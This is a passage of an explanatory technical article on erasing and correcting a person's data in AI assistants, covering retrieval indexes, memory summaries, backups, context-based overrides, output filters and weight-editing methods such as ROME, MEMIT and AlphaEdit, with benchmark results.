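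Backups need different treatment because a company usually can't edit a single record inside one. Demir suggests setting an expiry date for each backup and reapplying the recorded deletions after every restoration, before the system serves users again. The list of deletions must also be stored outside the live database so that it survives the failure that makes a restoration necessary. The list should contain identifiers, not the address itself. The company can rehearse the procedure by restoring an old backup onto an isolated machine and searching for the document.

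Asking the assistant for the address is a poor substitute for these inspections, because retrieval can miss a record that still exists. If the passage with Ana's address ranks sixth and the software passes only the first five to the model, the assistant will answer as if the address had been deleted, but a differently worded question may rank the passage higher and bring the address back.

### Replacing a false record

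The fraud claim requires a correction as well as a deletion. If the index contains a blog post that wrongly says Ana was convicted and the company only deletes it, the index may have nothing left about whether she was convicted. The model may then answer from its weights, which could contain the same claim, or from an article about the other surveyor's trial.

The company should therefore add a record such as "Ana Rovik has no criminal convictions, according to a certificate dated 3 November 2026." The date matters because ordinary similarity search does not favour newer records. If another copy of the blog post remains, its wording may be closer than the correction's to the question "Was Ana Rovik convicted of fraud?" With dates and a field showing which record replaces which, retrieval software can drop the old version. If both versions reach the model, it can still use the dates to identify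 the newer one. Xu and colleagues cite research on retrieval over changing facts that similarly concluded that updates may require the store to track versions.

Wu and colleagues note that graph indexes usually replace an entry by deleting it and then inserting the new one, so a user's search between the two steps would find neither version. The company can avoid this gap by adding the correction under a new identifier before it hides the blog post.

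The wording needs care too. Even a request for a good surveyor could bring up the record "reports of Ana Rovik's fraud conviction are false", and the assistant would then repeat the allegation to deny it. It is better to keep the history of the claim in a field that the model doesn't read.

If the source is an accurate article that quotes Ana as an expert, the company should leave it in place. The software may have caused the error by splitting the article so that the defendant's name is in one passage and Ana's comments are in the next. Adding the defendant's name to the start of every passage could fix this. In either case, the engineer should ask about Ana in several ways and confirm that the right text reaches the model and that the answer follows it.

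Nothing replaces the address, because a dated record of her new address would disclose where she lives now, and even a note that the old one is out of date would confirm that she once lived there.

### Summaries that outlive their source

Assistants with a long-term memory often write summaries of past conversations, and these can remain after the original messages are deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measures this using invented users with secret codes. Each case was run twice. In one run, an agent (a model with a persistent memory) received a message containing the code, and the test software added a summary of the messages to its memory, then deleted the original message. The other run was identical except that the agent received a neutral message instead. The model's weights never changed. If only the first agent can later state the code, the code must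 have come from the deleted message and not from a guess.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the exact code in response to a single direct question in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar templates and names. The agents that had never seen the code did not produce it in any case. When the memory held individual messages and no summaries, deleting the message reduced recovery to zero.

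These summaries joined the messages word for word, so it isn't surprising that the code survived in them. In the next, more informative experiment, the researchers split each code into a region, a word and a number, and stored these as three separate records along with a public rule for joining them. The complete code appeared nowhere in the text the model could read, yet three models still produced it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out the number, no model recovered a full code, but the models still produced the region and the word in most cases. Ana's address could survive in the same way if one saved memory held the street and another held the house number, and a search for the full address would miss both.

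The researchers then tried provenance-based deletion, in which the test software kept a record of which messages went into each summary. It removed every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages. Recovery fell to zero in every setting tested, including the one with separate parts.

This shows that the method works when the provenance record is complete, as it was by design in this test. In a deployed assistant, a language model typically writes the summaries, and a detail can pass from one summary to the next without anyone recording the link. The test also used invented strings as secrets and counted a disclosure only when the exact string appeared, so it would not count a memory that described Ana's home as "the white house opposite the chapel".

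Saleh and colleagues also tested a filter that stops an agent from saving the exact code again. It blocked every such attempt, but the agent could still recover the code from the old summary. The filter is therefore useful after a clean-up but can't replace it.

The scoring could also hide a disclosure. With one answer format, about three quarters of the replies from two of the models contained the code on the main set of cases, but both models' official score was zero because the scoring software looked for the code in the wrong field. A test for Ana's address should search the whole reply.

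*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (June 2026) compares ways of deleting information from an agent's memory. The researchers hid a random token in each of 50 chat histories and let the system extract key facts into summaries. They then deleted the token in different ways and tried to recover it with direct questions, indirect questions and attempts to trick the agent into revealing its memory. The table gives the share of tokens they recovered when the memory used key-fact summaries.

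| Deletion mode | What the system does | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-only | Removes the token from the original messages | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Re-summarising | Also writes new summaries from the cleaned messages | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Full purge | Removes the token from messages and summaries and recomputes the embeddings | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Redaction | Replaces the token everywhere with a marker and recomputes the embeddings | 0.00 | 0.00 |

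Raw-only deletion did not measurably reduce recovery from the 20% of tokens that GPT-4o-mini revealed when the researchers deleted nothing. That baseline was low because the summaries had already left out most of the tokens. Some tokens remained after re-summarising because the system did not fully remove the old summaries before it wrote new ones. This probably explains the difference from AfterDeleteBench, where the software removed the affected summaries first and rebuilding brought recovery to zero. The company should also remove affected summaries before rebuilding them.

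The zeros are less conclusive than they look. With 50 histories, a true recovery rate of up to about 6% could produce no recoveries. The researchers also knew the exact string to remove, which is easier than finding every form of an address. They tested only what the agent would say. When the memory contained only raw messages, raw-only deletion also produced no recoveries, even though it leaves the old embeddings in place. An attacker with access to the files could still try to turn those embeddings back into text.

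### Facts that other records imply

A deleted fact can also be inferred from records that weren't derived from it. In *MEMLEAK*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied assistants that store a user's images as well as text. They created profiles of invented users, illustrated many of the facts with generated images and tagged each image with the fact it illustrated. They then deleted facts and asked a model that can read images to infer them from what was left. In one case, the deleted fact was that a user liked diving in warm tropical water. The model inferred it from a dive watch, a coral reef and a coastline in images tagged with other facts.

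Across 300 facts, the model recovered fewer facts as the researchers deleted more images. When the fact's own image remained, the model recovered 48.7% of the facts. After the researchers deleted every image tagged with the fact, it recovered 12.0% from the user's other images. They then had a model screen those images and remove any that seemed related, which reduced recovery to 2.0% but deleted 21% of the remaining images. For facts about location, the closest to Ana's request, the three figures were 25.8%, 16.7% and 1.5%. The model recovered nothing when it had no information about the user and 0.3% when it had another user's images, so guessing explains very little of the recovery.

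Even without images, the remaining text about the user was enough to recover 18.3% of the deleted facts, and screening the images does not prevent this. Wang and Zhang also tested Mem0, a commercial memory product, by deleting facts with its own delete function and then asking about them. They recovered 16.3%, but could not tell how much of this was inferred from images and how much came from text that Mem0 had failed to delete.

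The profiles were synthetic, and real albums may connect facts more or less closely. When Wang and Zhang substituted stock photographs, the 12.0% figure fell to 10.6%. This suggests that the generated images did not cause the effect, but the test did not use anyone's own pictures. A panel of three language models classified leaks. Its labels mostly matched human judgments, though less closely in the test that produced the 48.7% figure.

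Wang and Zhang count a deletion as failed if anything left in the same user's data reveals the fact. This test is too strict for many requests. For example, someone who asks an assistant to forget a diving preference has not asked it to delete a fifth of their photographs. Ana's specification covers hints that narrow her address to one house, so a photograph of her front door with the house number must be deleted, but a photograph of the village church can stay.

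### The address request, step by step

Suppose the planning document was split into 40 passages, two of which contain Ana's address. One user's saved memory includes her street, another memory from the same conversation includes the house number, and a cached answer includes both. The company could proceed as follows.

| Step | Action | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop serving the address | Turn on a temporary filter; exclude the document from retrieval | Test questions no longer bring the document into the model's input |
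| 2. Stop reinsertion | Record the deletion by identifier; make queued jobs consult the list | Run an old job on a test copy; it writes nothing |
| 3. Document | Redact every version and the extracted text | Open each version; search for spelling variants |
| 4. Passages | Delete all 40; produce new ones from the redacted text | Search for the street and the house number separately |
| 5. Embeddings | Delete the old ones; compute new ones | Old identifiers return nothing; read the closest matches to a sentence with the address |
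| 6. Index | Delete the entries from every replica; force a rebuild | Each rebuild finished after the deletion; no old entries in the files |
| 7. Saved memories and answers | Remove the street and the house number; delete affected summaries, then rebuild them | Search the underlying stores; ask in a new session and read the whole reply |
| 8. Cache | Delete linked answers, or empty the cache | Ask reworded questions twice |
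| 9. Related records | Review photographs and descriptions that could identify the house | A reviewer who doesn't know the address tries to find it from what remains |
| 10. Backups | Set expiry dates; reapply deletions after any restoration | Restore one backup onto an isolated machine and search it |

The company empties the cache late in the process because the assistant could otherwise refill it from a record the engineers have not yet cleaned. The two memories would be found in step 7, since neither contains the full address. If the search in step 6 finds old entries on disk, the request stays open even though the assistant no longer gives the address.

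The engineers then turn off the temporary filter in a test copy of the system and repeat their first test, with retrieval on and with it off. If the address now appears only with retrieval on, they have missed a stored copy. If it still appears with every store switched off, no further work on the stores will remove it.

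## Overriding a fact while the weights stay as they are

Suppose the tests show that the model can produce both Ana's address and the fraud claim from its weights. Changing the weights takes preparation and can damage other things the model does, so the company needs a temporary fix. It can add text to the model's input, filter the input or output, or attach a small extra memory that overrides the model's answers to certain questions. All of these methods leave the facts in the original weights.

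### A corrected record against the weights

When a user asks about Ana's past, retrieval software should place the corrected record in the model's input along with the question. The weights may still favour the old answer, so the reply depends on whether the record or the weights have the larger effect.

Researchers usually study such conflicts with false text, because they can then easily tell whether an answer came from the text or from what the model learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude, 84.0% for GPT-5.5 and 96.0% for Gemini. In that condition,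 Claude switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known.

Ana is obscure, so the model should be more likely to follow the record. But a user may return to an old chat in which the assistant has already called her a fraudster, so the engineers should test the record there as well as in new chats. The results also mean that if a model accepts a correction this readily, it will probably accept a false blog post too.

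Smaller open models resist more. In *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), researchers altered retrieved passages to contradict what four models with 7 or 8 billion weights had learned. Among answers that matched either source, 31% to 56% were the old answer. The researchers then built a dial that acts as the model chooses each token. Software runs the model on the question q alone and on the question with the retrieved text r. If the text makes the prediction less certain, the software treats this as a conflict and scores each candidate token x as

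score(x) = α · log p(x | q) + (1 − α) · log [p(x | r, q) / p(x | q)].

The first term reflects what the weights favour, and the second reflects how much the retrieved text raises the token's probability. Llama 3 8B gave the old answer in 43.5% of cases without the method, 9.9% with α at 0 and 71.9% with α at 1. The method needs access to token probabilities and roughly doubles the computation.

The wording of the correction and of the question also affects whether a model follows the correction. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with false statements about capitals and five other kinds of fact. Larger models tended to keep the learned answer more often. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow it, by a median of 19 percentage points. In the most extreme case, rephrasing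 the question changed how often a model kept the learned answer by at least 80 points. The company should therefore write its correction as a short passage that explains the certificate, and test it with many phrasings of the question.

Disputed facts may be harder to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time or is open to dispute predicts a model's resistance to supplied text better than the fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect from the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but most of the questions in that study concerned stable facts. If the training data contains both the fraud story and denials of it, the record may be less likely to override the story than Ana's obscurity suggests.

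### Telling the model which source to use

The company can also tell the model to prefer the record. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models in the study to answer only from the supplied document, they gave the document's false answer practically every time. When told instead to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

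Instructions worked less well in *Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), which used full passages and questions with more than one defensible answer. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its learned answer than when the passage agreed with it. When it had to use its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge to 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted it. Full passages resemble the contents of a document index more than single sentences do, so the company shouldn't assume an instruction will settle every conflict.

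Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage increased the models' reliance on it about as much as adding an explanation did. If retrieval returns three copies of the false blog post and one correction, the model may follow the blog post.

An operator can put the correction, or an order not to discuss Ana's address, directly into the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. The model then gets it even if retrieval would have missed the record. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, told models to answer as though they had never known the Harry Potter books. This roughly halved Llama 2 7B's score on a test of familiarity with the series, but also cut its accuracy on an unrelated commonsense test from 57.7% to 18.9%. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, a one-line instruction did not change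 the answers. Newer models follow instructions better, but the company should still test the model on unrelated tasks after adding an instruction.

### In-context unlearning

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses examples instead of an instruction. To unlearn a film review labeled "positive" in the training data, the method puts the review at the start of the prompt with a different label. It then adds a few correctly labeled examples, which keep the false label from distorting the model's answers too much, and ends with the user's question. The aim is to make the model about as confident when classifying the review as if it had never trained on it.

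One test of unlearning without changing the weights checked whether unlearned examples could be distinguished from ones the model had never seen. On a question-answering dataset with ten deletions, the test detected 1.40% of the unlearned examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%, down from 2.47% before unlearning, while guessing would detect 1%. Accuracy on other questions fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. For Llama 2 7B, the method ran on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, while unlearning by further training needed 80 gigabytes.

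*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the method was tested mainly on classification and that it produces wrong answers instead of forgetting. The second objection rules the method out for Ana's address, because every prompt would have to pair her name with somebody else's address, and the model might give that address to a user. Prompts also grow with each deletion, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to extract the examples in them.

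### Input and output filters

An input filter checks the question before the model answers, and an output filter checks the draft answer before the user sees it. The simplest filters search for specific words, such as Ana's street name. A trained classifier can recognise some rewordings. A second language model can check the meaning, but this requires another model call.

Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, combine a cheap check with a more careful one. Their software groups the material to be forgotten by embedding, and a language model writes a readable refusal rule for each group. For Ana, a rule might say, "The user wants to know where the surveyor Ana Rovik lives." The software keeps the rules and each group's average embedding, called a centroid. For a new question x, it computes

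d(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) between x and its k nearest centroids.

If d(x) is above a threshold, the assistant answers normally. Otherwise, a language model checks whether any of the nearest rules applies. In one test, the checks took 116 to 204 milliseconds for questions about the forbidden topics and 45 milliseconds for general ones, most of which never reached the second check.

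On one TOFU task, a simpler filter, based on a trained classifier, blocked every forbidden question in English, but only 32.5% when the questions were translated into Portuguese and 20% in Russian. ICCU, which uses a multilingual embedding model, blocked 97.5% in English, 95% in Portuguese and 100% in Russian. It also refused 12.2% of the permitted questions in Russian, compared with 7.5% in English.

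Pan and Wang say the original examples cannot be recovered from the centroids. That is doubtful for a request as small as Ana's, because the average embedding of a few sentences about one address may be close to the embedding of the address itself. The company should protect the centroid like any other embedding of her address.

### Side memories

A side memory holds edits outside the original weights, along with a rule for when each applies. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares several designs. In SERAC, a small classifier decides whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a separate small model answers. GRACE works inside the main model. It stores the internal representation of an edited question, and when a later question produces a similar representation, GRACE replaces it with one that leads to the edited answer.

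WISE copies one weight matrix, W, from a late layer of the model and trains only the copy, W′, on the edits. For each question x, it computes

routing score = ‖a(x) · (W′ − W)‖,

where a(x) is the input to that matrix. Training makes this score large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones. The model uses W′ if the score exceeds the lowest score among the edits, and W otherwise.

Wang and colleagues tested how well edits carried over to rephrased questions in Llama 2 7B. With one edit, GRACE scored 0.99 out of 1 on the original question but 0.36 on rephrasings, while WISE scored 0.98 and 0.92. After 1,000 edits, GRACE scored 0.93 and 0.08, and WISE 0.77 and 0.72. Neither method changed the answers to unrelated questions. GRACE might therefore correct the answer to "Does Ana Rovik have a conviction?" but not the answer to "Has a court ever found Ana Rovik guilty?"

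In *MemLLM*, Modarressi, Köksal and colleagues (2024) store facts in a database as triples such as (Washington D.C., capital of, United States). They fine-tune the model once to extract triples from text and to request them while writing an answer. After that, an operator can change a fact by editing the database. The model sometimes misses a relation or extracts a wrong one.

Deleting the triple (Ana Rovik, convicted of, fraud) has the same drawback as deleting the blog post without a replacement. When a search returns nothing, MemLLM removes the search from the model's input, and the model continues from its weights. Replacing the triple with one such as (Ana Rovik, criminal record, none) would be safer.

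| Measure | Access needed | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected record | Document store and retrieval software | A search and a longer input | Retrieval misses it, or the model keeps the old answer |
| System prompt | Operator's instructions | Extra tokens in every conversation | The model ignores it, or unrelated answers get worse |
| In-context unlearning | Prompt and the examples to be forgotten | Grows with each deletion | Lower accuracy; private examples in the prompt |
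| Filter | Software around the model | From a word search to another model call | Misses rewordings or blocks harmless answers |
| SERAC | Software around the model | A classifier check; sometimes a second model | The small model handles new phrasings poorly |
| GRACE, WISE | Model's internals | A routing check per question; training for new edits | The edit doesn't carry over to a rephrased question |
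| MemLLM | Weights, for the initial fine-tuning, and a database | Database searches while writing | A missing or wrong triple |

### How filters compare with unlearning by further training

Thaker and colleagues found that simple filters did surprisingly well on unlearning benchmarks. On TOFU, a filter that searched for the forbidden authors' names blocked 92% to 100% of the forbidden questions and none of the permitted ones. It worked partly because of a flaw in the benchmark, where nearly every question includes the name of the author it is about.

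On the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test about dangerous topics, however, a filter was less effective than RMU, an unlearning method that retrains the model's internal representations. The filter cut accuracy from 63.7% to 47.5%, while RMU cut it to 31.2%. Both left general knowledge almost intact.

Pan and Wang applied three removal requests in succession, which is harder on methods that retrain the model each time. On Qwen3-14B, the gradient ascent method cut biology accuracy from 79.6% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing, but it also cut general-knowledge accuracy from 74.7% to 23.9%. O³, which is designed for successive requests, cut biology accuracy to 25.6% and left general-knowledge accuracy at 61.9%. ICCU's filter cut biology accuracy to 27.1% and left general-knowledge accuracy at 73.1%. These tests measure only answers, so they can't show whether the knowledge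 is still in the weights, but with ICCU it certainly is, as Pan and Wang acknowledge.

### When suppression is enough

Thaker and colleagues argue that when users can reach a model only through its provider, its outputs affect them, whatever its weights contain. If the provider has released the weights, unlearning does not change the copies that other people hold. The researchers add that unlearning a fact through further training can leave it recoverable, and in their experiments such training was more likely than prompting to make a model invent answers. An invented answer about Ana's past could be as harmful as the answer it replaced.

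Suppression also has practical advantages. The company can switch on a filter within minutes, read its rules and reverse a mistake. If an impostor made the request in Ana's name, an engineer can delete the ICCU rule without retraining the model.

That same ease makes the protection fragile. A software update could remove the filter, or another team could connect the model to a product that never had one. If someone steals the weights, or the company later releases them, people can run the model without the filter. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that a refusal alone doesn't show that a fact has been removed, and the UK regulator has similar doubts about filters.

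Thaker and colleagues are right about the immediate harm. While the company controls all access to the model, a well-tested filter can protect Ana's address sooner than any change to the weights. But if she has asked for erasure, the company still has to meet that request. Thaker and colleagues suggest using guardrails until the provider can retrain the model.

### The fraud claim, question by question

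Suppose the company adds the corrected record and an output filter that blocks any answer containing both "Ana Rovik" and "fraud". The table shows where each could fail.

| User's request | Corrected record | Word filter |
|---|---|---|
| "Does Ana Rovik have a fraud conviction?" | Retrieval should find it | Blocks a false "yes", but also "Ana Rovik has no fraud conviction" |
| "Can I trust Ana Rovik with a client's money?" | May rank below pages about her work | Misses "Be careful, given her past" |
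| "Which local surveyors have been to prison?" | May not appear, because the question doesn't name her | Misses her name in a list without the word "fraud" |
| "Did Ana Rovik commit (A) theft, (B) fraud or (C) neither?" | Should help if the model follows it | Misses an answer that consists only of "B" |
| The first question in Portuguese | Depends on whether the search works across languages | Misses the Portuguese word for fraud |
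| "Write a short biography of Ana Rovik" | May not appear | Misses "she later served a sentence" |

The company could use the record to check answers instead of blocking words. After the model drafts an answer, a second model call would use the question, the draft and the record to check whether the draft states or implies that Ana has a conviction. If it does, the assistant would write a new answer with the record in its input. This check would allow an accurate denial and could catch the bare "B" and the hint about her past. It would also keep the record out of answers to ordinary requests for a surveyor.

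The check adds time and cost to every answer it examines, and the second model can make mistakes too. If it learned the same false claim, it might accept a draft that repeats it. The engineers should test the check with the claim in many forms, including answers that never use Ana's name, and repeat the tests with retrieval and the check switched off. If the claim returns, any product that uses the model without retrieval and the check can still repeat it, and correcting it there requires changing the weights.

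## Editing a single fact in the weights

If the company owns the model and wants it to stop calling Ana a fraudster, even in products without a corrected record or answer check, it can use knowledge editing to change a few of the model's weight matrices. The best-known methods are based on a theory about which part of the model works as a memory.

### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately using two large matrices. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading these two matrices as a memory. If x is the internal representation at one position, the feed-forward part computes

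FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V.

Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer multiplies x by every key to get one coefficient per key, and f sets the negative coefficients to zero. The output is the sum of the values weighted by their coefficients.

To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Human annotators found at least one pattern for every sampled key. In lower layers, the passages often ended with the same word, while in upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. But no single row holds a fact. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable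 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of these layers.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run records every internal state while the model predicts "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". The third repeats the noisy run but restores a single state from the first. If this makes "Seattle" more probable, that state carried information the answer depends on.

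Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. At this position, feed-forward parts had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

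### The rank-one update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same paper, changes W, the second matrix of one such layer. It treats the whole list of coefficients that reaches W as a single key, k, and the output, Wk, as a value, v. To find Ana's key, the engineers put her name after each of 50 short random openings and average the coefficients at the last token of the name. They then search for v\*, a replacement output that makes the model complete "Ana Rovik's criminal record is" with "clean". The search penalises changes to how the model completes "Ana Rovik is a", which helps keep its answers about her profession the same.

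The new matrix, W′, must satisfy W′k = v\* and disturb other facts as little as possible. Let K now be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and V the matrix of their values. ROME assumes that training has made W the best fit, the matrix that minimises ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

W′ must minimise the same error while meeting the new condition. A Lagrange multiplier, Λ (here a column of numbers), enforces the condition, and setting the derivative to zero now gives

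W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric,

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by k and setting the result equal to v\* gives the multiplier:

Λ = (v\* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the output the engineers want and the current one, and the denominator is a single number that scales this gap. Nobody can list every key a model uses, so the engineers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change to the weights has rank one because it is one column multiplied by one row. It changes the output for any other key q by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀq, so the effect is larger for people whose keys overlap more with Ana's.

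### Many facts at once, and protected keys

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, computes one change for a whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, R contains the gaps between the wanted and current outputs, and C₀ is a weighted version of C. A larger weighting factor protects old facts more but fits the new ones less exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. The first layer closes a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. The software recomputes the keys after each step because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

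In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) add a stricter form of protection. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P that removes the directions those keys use. Multiplying an update Δ by P gives ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the outputs for the protected keys stay the same. In practice the protection is approximate, because the software still lets updates use directions that the keys barely use.

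Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Ana's key is k = (1, 0), the wanted output is v\* = (0, 1), and another surveyor's key is q = (0.6, 0.8). ROME's formula gives Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The update corrects Ana's output, but because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6, it also shifts the other surveyor's output by 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (−0.6, 0.6).

To protect q, the engineers subtract the part of k that points along it, which leaves Pk = k − 0.6q = (0.64, −0.48). They use this as the row of the update and divide by (Pk)ᵀk = 0.64, so that the edit still has its full effect on k. The new row has no overlap with q, since 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. (AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, which the example leaves out so that the edit is exact.)

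| Key | Original output | After the plain update | After the projected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Other surveyor, (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Someone else, (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The last row shows a drawback of the projected update. It changes the result for this person, which the plain update did not, because their key was not on the protected list. A list sampled from Wikipedia facts would probably omit Ana's neighbours and colleagues too. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it has far more room for edits, though the room is still limited.

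### Scores for single and mass edits

Researchers usually score an edit on three measures. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the exact prompt used to make them, generalisation is the share that succeed on rephrasings of that prompt, and locality (or specificity) is the share of questions about similar subjects that the model still answers correctly. An edit to Ana's record should carry over to "Has Ana Rovik ever been convicted?" without changing the record of a surveyor who really was convicted.

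Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact benchmark to test ROME. It contains 21,919 false facts, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They are false so that a method can't score well on what the model has already learned. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. The locality test checks that the true answer remains more probable for a similar subject. In the table, the single-edit row is from the ROME paper, and the other rows with one or 10,000 edits are from the MEMIT paper. The rows with 2,000 edits are from Fang and colleagues, who applied the edits in batches of 100. MEND trains a second network to propose the weight changes.

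| Method | Model | Edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-J | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 10,000, one by one | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-J | 10,000 at once | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 10,000 at once | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000 at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
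| MEMIT | GPT-J | 2,000 in sequence | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 2,000 in sequence | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| None | Llama 3 8B | 0 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in sequence | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in sequence | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

These scores are easy to misread because each compares only two probabilities. Tossing a coin would give about 50% on all three, and ROME scores about that after 10,000 edits. MEND's locality is high because it changed almost nothing. Fine-tuning has excellent efficacy, but the edited model's text became so repetitive that the researchers called it a complete generation failure. AlphaEdit has the best results when edits are made in sequence, but its locality on Llama 3 fell by more than 21 points despite the projection.

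For one correction, the results are good. They come from small models, though: the largest that MEMIT edited had 20 billion weights.

### Facts that should follow from the edit

If Ana has no conviction, she has not served a sentence and doesn't belong on a list of surveyors who have been to prison. ROME ties its change to the key that the model computes at the end of her name. A question that never mentions her, such as a request for that list, doesn't produce this key, so the edit can't directly affect the answer until the answer names her.

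Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so that prompt needs a separate edit. The engineers would need one edit for "Ana Rovik's criminal record is" and another for "The local surveyor convicted of fraud is".

When an edit does spread, the model may invent details. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with the physician Joseph Lister and said he was known for inventing the first vaccine. These details are consistent with the edit but were not part of it. An edit that gives Ana a clean record might similarly make the model invent an acquittal, which would still link her to a trial that never involved her.

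Varied training text seems to help a model use a new fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained small models on invented facts by ordinary fine-tuning and by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's answers. For example, they trained models on the fact that an invented metal melts when it gets cold, then asked whether a vessel made of it would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict score required the right conclusion, and a lenient score also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. When fine-tuning repeated the same sentence, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points above strict ones, so the models could often state a fact they could not apply. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points.

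This was not a test of ROME or MEMIT, but *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure to update related facts as a known weakness of both methods. A high generalisation score covers only rephrasings of the same question, so the engineers should test the consequences of Ana's edit separately.

### Damage from repeated edits

Other people will probably complain after Ana, and each new edit changes weights that earlier edits have already changed. In GPT-J, ROME worked well for up to 10 edits, but its performance had begun to deteriorate by 32 edits.

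AlphaEdit keeps working through many more edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main scores after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to 48% or 49% in all four models, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, it had recovered to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3 8B, but it had not recovered in the other two models. They could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artifact of the test.

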